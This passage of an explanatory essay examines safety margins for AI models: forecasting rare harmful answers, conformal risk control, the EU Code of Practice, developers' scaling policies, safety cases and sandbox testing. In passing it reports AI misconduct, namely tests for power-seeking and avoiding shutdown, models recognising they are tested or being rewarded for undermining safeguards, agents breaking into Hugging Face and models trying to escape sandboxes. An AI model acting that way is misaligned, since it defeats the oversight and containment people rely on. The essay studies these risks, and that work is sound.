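Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for a way to learn more from each query. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query may produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer, and a single trial would probably record a refusal. The team therefore estimates each query's chance of producing the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Engineers similarly learn more by loading specimens until they break than by recording only whether they pass.

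The method has five steps:

1. Draw the test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query, either by running it many times or by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful text.
3. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten queries with the highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
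5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives an estimate for the worst query among n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10⁴, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 10³. The exponent drops by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of queries increases tenfold. On a straight line, it drops by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 for 10,000 queries and about 1.7 for 100,000. The worst query among 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer about 1 time in 49, compared with about 1 time in 1,000 for the worst query in the test.

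The team tried the method on queries asking Anthropic's models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk, compared with 72 per cent across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, because developers would release the model with false confidence.

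The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, which is larger than these percentages suggest. If that average and the 72 per cent describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of these misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average error was less than 2 percentage points. Even so, a developer can't rely on a single forecast to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk.

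Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. They generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that give a model its role) and asked the model multiple-choice questions under them. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the small test had made the model likely to choose the bad answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The team cautions that answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

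The forecasts depend on three assumptions:

- **The queries in use resemble those in the test.** This fails if attackers study the model and adapt, or if users find new purposes for it.
- **The top of the distribution really follows a straight line.** Ten points are few, and a different set of test queries could give a different slope. Engineers have the same problem with thirty ceramic bars.
- **The line continues beyond the range anyone has checked.** Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase.

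The measure may be most useful after release. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability among real queries to see how close a model is to a harmful answer that it has not yet given. An operator could then act when that probability reaches, for example, 1 in 1,000, before the harmful answer appears. Like the water level in a tailings dam, the probability shows how much margin is left. Because it comes from real queries, the operator also depends less on how closely tests resemble actual use.

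### A threshold with a correction for luck

Some models are wrong often enough for testers to measure the error rate directly, but a limited test may happen to contain too many easy cases. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a correction for this that works for any model and any distribution of data.

Imagine a model that answers customers' questions but passes a question to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer wrong answers and more work for people. Let R be the average loss in a test of n examples, where a wrong answer from the model counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Let B be the largest possible loss on one example, here 1, and α the target. The method chooses the lowest threshold at which

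[n/(n + 1)] × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 examples and a target of 1 per cent, this becomes 0.999R + 0.001 ≤ 0.01, so R can be at most 0.9009 per cent, or 9 wrong answers. The formula in effect adds one wrong answer for the next question, which makes 10 errors in 1,000. With 9,999 examples it allows 99 errors, or 0.99 per cent. With 99 it allows none, and with fewer than 99 no threshold meets the condition, so the model has to pass every question to a person. A target of one in a million would require 999,999 examples without an error.

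The resulting margin is small: the target divided by the permitted error rate is about 1.1. The guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, not to each threshold it produces. With 999 examples and finely graded confidence scores, the true error rate is above 1 per cent in nearly half the repetitions, and above about 1.6 per cent in 1 out of 20. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence in a particular threshold needs a stricter limit.

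The method requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if this condition fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Raising an AI setting doesn't always move performance in the same direction. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, for example, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning effort and 17.5 per cent with low effort.

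Two papers from 2026 relax this requirement. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* shows that the guarantee can still hold if the procedure is stable, meaning that adding or removing one example barely changes the result. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* shows that, when the procedure chooses among m fixed settings using n examples, the error can exceed the target by an amount on the order of √(log m / n). For 100 settings and 999 examples, that is about 7 percentage points, or about seven times a target of 1 per cent.

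The test examples must also resemble the cases in use. Suppose 2 per cent of customers' questions are of a kind missing from the test, and the model answers all of them wrongly with high confidence. The total error rate is then about 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If developers know how the mix of questions will differ, they can give more weight to the test examples that will become more common, but they can't do this for a kind of question that the test doesn't contain.

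For unknown differences, Angelopoulos and colleagues offer only a weak bound. For each test example, it adds a term that depends on how much the example's source differs from that of the new case. With 999 examples, a difference of 0.001 for each adds almost 100 percentage points, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

### Reserves for conditions that nobody can predict

Developers usually train a model to minimize average error on the data they have. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) pointed out that this ignores the possibility that the data don't match the conditions of use. He proposed "safety reserves", adapted from the engineer's factor of safety.

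Let θ stand for the unknown conditions, R(h, θ) for the risk of a model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) for the lowest risk any model could achieve if its developers knew θ. A developer can choose the model with the smallest worst-case ratio R(h, θ)/R*(θ), which corresponds to a safety factor, or the smallest worst-case difference R(h, θ) − R*(θ), which corresponds to a safety margin.

Suppose three models diagnose a disease. The developer expects 90 per cent of patients to come from ordinary hospitals, where the lowest possible error rate is 2 per cent, and the rest from a specialist hospital, where it is 6 per cent.

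| Model | Error, ordinary hospitals | Error, specialist hospital | Expected average error | Worst ratio to best possible | Worst difference from best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 15% | 3.3% | 2.5 | 9 points |
| B | 3% | 12% | 3.9% | 2.0 | 6 points |
| C | 5% | 7% | 5.2% | 2.5 | 3 points |

Model A has the lowest average error, B the lowest ratio and C the smallest difference. C's average error is 1.9 percentage points higher than A's, but accepting that increase provides a reserve, as extra steel does in a beam. If every patient turns out to come from the specialist hospital, C makes fewer than half as many errors as A.

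Varshney's ratio compares a model with the best one possible, whereas an engineer's factor of safety compares strength with load. A model with a ratio of 1 can therefore still be too dangerous to use, because even the best one possible might be. The developer also has to list the conditions that might occur and estimate the risk under each, which leaves out any condition the developer hasn't thought of. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the unwanted behaviour of its long-running model, and the company concluded that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of evaluations.

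For such cases Varshney recommended a different protection, called safe fail, in which a model declines to decide and a person takes over. He warned that the model's own confidence means little for cases that are rare in the training data, so those should always go to a person.

An agent that works for days makes too many decisions for a person to check each one, and OpenAI found that a series of steps can be unacceptable even when every step looks fine. Its new monitor reviews the whole series and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. OpenAI tested the new safeguards on kinds of failure it had already seen, by replaying a small set of cases in which its model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

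## Safety margins in AI regulation and company policies

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Developers who sign it agree to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Code takes the term from engineering but sets no formula or minimum, so each developer has to decide how large the margin should be and what to measure it in.

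### The margin in Measure 4.1

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers "systemic" risks from the most capable models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Under Measure 4.1, signatories divide each risk into tiers according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. Signatories then explain how they use the tiers to decide which risks are acceptable, and they apply the tiers with a safety margin.

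The margin has to be "appropriate" for the risk and allow for three kinds of error:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may have understated its ability, or similar assessments may have been wrong before.
- The safeguards may fail because someone gets round them or switches them off.

Suppose a developer measures a model's ability by the longest task it can complete, in hours of a skilled person's work. In tests the model completes 4-hour tasks, and the next tier starts at 16 hours, so the margin is a factor of 4. If the tests showed only half of the model's real ability and better tools later add 50 per cent, it can complete tasks of 4 × 2 × 1.5 = 12 hours, and the margin was large enough. If the two multipliers are 2.5 and 2 instead, it can complete 20-hour tasks and is already in the next tier.

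The third kind of error needs its own allowance, measured in a different unit. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests and attackers find a trick that lowers this to 90, ten times as many harmful requests get through, even though the model has not changed.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. If they have not, or can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before continuing and may have to restrict, withhold or recall the model. They then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

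Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate is useful in the same way as a P–F interval. If new safeguards take six months to build and a model could reach the next tier in four, the developer should have started building them two months ago.

The Code doesn't require numbers for any of this. A signatory may express a risk as a probability distribution or as "moderate" or "critical". Before releasing a model, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report with details of its safety margins. The developer can send the report through a secure channel, so it could include a numerical margin that the public never sees.

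### A voluntary code and a binding law

No developer has to sign the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may follow the Code or show in another appropriate way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding and requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. These duties don't mention a safety margin.

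The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained powers to enforce them, which include requesting information, demanding access to a model and ordering a recall. A developer doesn't break the law merely by leaving out the margin, but it must show by other means that it has dealt with the risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects that the chapter may also influence what people outside Europe regard as normal practice.

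The law does use one number to decide which models it covers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that the duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them far from the most capable. A fixed amount of computing is easy to measure, but its relation to danger changes as the technology improves.

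### A buffer measured in computing effort

Anthropic based a margin on computing effort in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic planned to repeat its tests whenever "effective compute" had grown by a set factor. Effective compute is the computing effort of training, adjusted so that a method twice as efficient counts as a doubling. The tests were also meant to leave a buffer by giving a warning some way below the dangerous level. Accounts of the policy usually give the growth between tests as a factor of 4 and the buffer as a factor of 6.

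Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 6 units of effective compute, and the tests are designed to trigger at 1 unit. In the worst case, a model passes at just under 1 unit and the next test comes at just under 4. Effective compute can then grow by a factor of 1.5 (6/4) before the model is dangerous. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, that leaves about three and a half months to finish the evaluation and stop training.

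This published margin has a number and a unit, and, as with the pump bearing, the gap between tests has to be smaller than the buffer. But the margin can tolerate only a small error. If the testers draw out too little of the model's ability, so that the test triggers only at 2 units, a model could pass at just under 2, become dangerous, and not be tested again until just under 8.

Compute also measures the resources used to train a model, not the abilities that make it dangerous. A sixfold buffer is adequate only if the dangerous ability needs at least six times the compute at which the warning test triggers, and nobody had measured how much that ratio varies between abilities.

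Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors.

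The rewrite introduced a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic calls these goals "no hard commitments", though it says missing them would reflect poorly on the company. Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of these reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has a section on external review.

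Anthropic made the change partly because the levels had been hard to apply. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected. Frequent reports give outsiders more evidence than a single buffer did. But a margin protects people only if somebody is required to stop when it runs out, and the new policy weakens that requirement.

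### Thresholds that a developer cannot rule out

Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into its tests by setting an alert threshold below each "critical capability level", to catch a model that might reach that level before the next round of tests. The company's Frontier Safety Framework had reached version 3.0 by September 2025, according to a list by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Like Anthropic's buffer, the alert threshold works only if models don't improve faster between tests than the testers expect.

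OpenAI applies its margin when it interprets test results. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU Code and a Californian law, promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give a number. For example, OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the ability seen in a single round of testing as a minimum, because better tools or prompts may reveal more.

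The resulting margin grows with uncertainty, as a good structural margin does. Suppose a dangerous level corresponds to 60 points on some test and a model scores 50. If the error in the score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 50 + 1.645 × 5, or about 58, so the developer can rule out that the model has reached the dangerous level. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the limit is about 66, which is too high to rule that out. Better testing could bring the limit back below 60 without any change to the model, just as better measurements raise the ratio of margin to uncertainty for a detonator.

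But OpenAI's framework doesn't specify a confidence level, and it describes its tiers in words. A model reaches the highest tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Two careful testers could disagree about how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's staff make the final decision through what the company calls a holistic judgment of all the evidence. METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models, also used the words "appropriate safety margins" in its template for such frameworks.

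A second OpenAI document, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets out when the company needs safeguards. A model that reaches a "High" threshold may not be deployed until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold must also have such safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

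### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. The proposal concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and criticises how AI alignment researchers have adopted the method from other industries.

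OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's training guidelines do not cover the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

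The argument has to cover how developers train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. One recommendation is to track how often models recognise they are being tested, and to stop further work if the rate reaches a set level. This is close to a numerical limit, though The Indian Express doesn't report a value for it.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes how people would check the argument. A colleague outside the group that wrote it looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the training run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time.

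These checks would help with some failures more than others. An automatic stop protects against an alert that nobody reads. But in June 2026, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the staff on call read the alert and decided to carry on, so an automatic stop alone would have changed nothing.

The vetoes are a form of duplication. If each of three leaders has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, independently of the others, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. But if the safety case leaves out the evidence of the flaw, all three will probably miss it, a common-cause failure. The dissenting report is valuable because its author is supposed to look for what the case omits.

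By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company also cites its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of slowing down to meet its standards.

By 16 November OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine, for instance, whether training rewarded models for undermining their safeguards and whether monitoring would detect an attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors but objects that they won't have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

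### A proof test for a sandbox

OpenAI trains its models in sandboxes, closed computer environments meant to keep them off the internet. It tests the sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This resembles a proof test, with the sandbox's security as the strength and the models' ability to escape as the load. A more capable model therefore leaves less margin, even if the sandbox is unchanged.

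Manufacturers proof-test gas tanks at 1.25 times their operating pressure or more. But if the strongest model available for testing is also the one that OpenAI needs to contain, the load in the test is no higher than in service. The testers could raise the load, for example by giving the attacking models a plan of the defences, more time or more computing power, but nobody can measure whether the resulting overload is 5 per cent or 50.

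### Comparing the provisions with a structural margin

A structural margin has a unit, a measured scatter, a target probability of failure and a record to calibrate against. The AI provisions have only parts of these:

| | Structural codes | AI rules and company policies |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Load or stress | Effective compute in Anthropic's 2023 buffer; otherwise mostly descriptions of ability |
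| Measured scatter | Coefficients of variation from tests on many specimens | Signatories of the EU Code consider the accuracy of past assessments, but the Code sets no figure |
| Target failure probability | Often near 1 in 100,000 a year | Each signatory of the EU Code sets its own criteria, which may be in words |
| Record | Decades of experience with similar structures | A few years of experience with models that keep changing |

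In late 2026, OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would use a common unit based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Before a model passed a limit, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

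If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp[−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)]

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two pieces of text, its perplexity is 4, which means it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely pieces. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

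Perplexity is a smooth measure, so it is less likely to jump than the score on a single test. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories. One likely reason is that developers split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/9. A model that treats the word as one piece has a perplexity of 9 on it, while a model that splits it into two pieces, each with a probability of 1/3, has a perplexity of 3.

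Pachocki also acknowledges that the measure doesn't count improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which can make a model much more capable. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Even a perfect unit of this kind would need a second measurement to link it to harm, because a model's skill at predicting text doesn't show whether it can break into a computer.

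Data on scatter should be easier to supply. Developers could record how far each model's later performance exceeded its first assessment. If later performance was less than 3 times the first assessment in each of 29 past cases, they could be 95 per cent confident that a factor of 3 covers at least 90 per cent of such assessments. The same calculation is behind a B-basis value for aircraft metal. It would give signatories a way to use "historical accuracy", which the Code already mentions. The calculation assumes, however, that the next model resembles the previous ones.

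Setting a target probability involves policy as well as measurement. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. This definition doesn't specify how small the probability of such harm has to be.

IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an outside proposal, tentatively suggests yearly probabilities as risk thresholds. If a company chose 1 in 10,000 for level ASL-4, its threshold for ASL-3 would be a hundred times lower, or 1 in a million. These thresholds apply to the risk before safeguards, so a company could use them to decide when to add protection. Unlike a structural target, they do not specify how much risk may remain afterwards.

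Experience could not confirm such low probabilities in time to be useful. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 developer-years without a disaster to show that a developer causes one less than once in 10,000 years, or 2,000 years for fifteen companies. Methods for forecasting rare failures from small tests can shorten that time only by adding assumptions about failures too rare to appear in the tests.

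### Early factors and changing models

A defender of the present rules can reply that engineering also began with safety factors set by judgment. The British commission on railway iron settled on a factor of 6 long before anyone could calculate a reliability index, and that factor was still better than none. By this argument, regulators should ask for a margin now and refine it as evidence arrives. Requiring developers to report the details of their margins could produce some of that evidence.

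AI models can change faster between inspections than bridges do. Bridges corrode and traffic gets heavier, but usually over years. Developers can give an existing model new tools or further training within weeks, and may replace it within months. The Code allows for this by requiring a new assessment before a developer releases a deliberate change that undermines the previous assessment. It also requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions.

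Frequent updates keep the assessment current, but they don't supply the kind of record that engineers used to calibrate early safety factors. Engineers could break hundreds of iron bars and apply the results to the next bridge because it used much the same iron. In 2023 Anthropic contrasted its upper safety levels with the highest biosafety levels, which cover germs that already exist. It compared writing rules for AI systems nobody had built yet to "building the airplane while flying it".

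For common and easily recognised errors, an AI developer can build up a track record faster than any bridge owner. A widely used model may answer a billion queries a day, so three days without a certain kind of error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it happens less than once in a billion queries.

This record is much weaker evidence about a disaster that depends on a new ability or an unusual situation. All the copies of a model share the same flaws, so a billion ordinary queries may never trigger the flaw that would cause the disaster. The next model may also have abilities that the last one lacked. After a few weeks of use, developers could justify a smaller margin against ordinary errors, but not against this kind of disaster.
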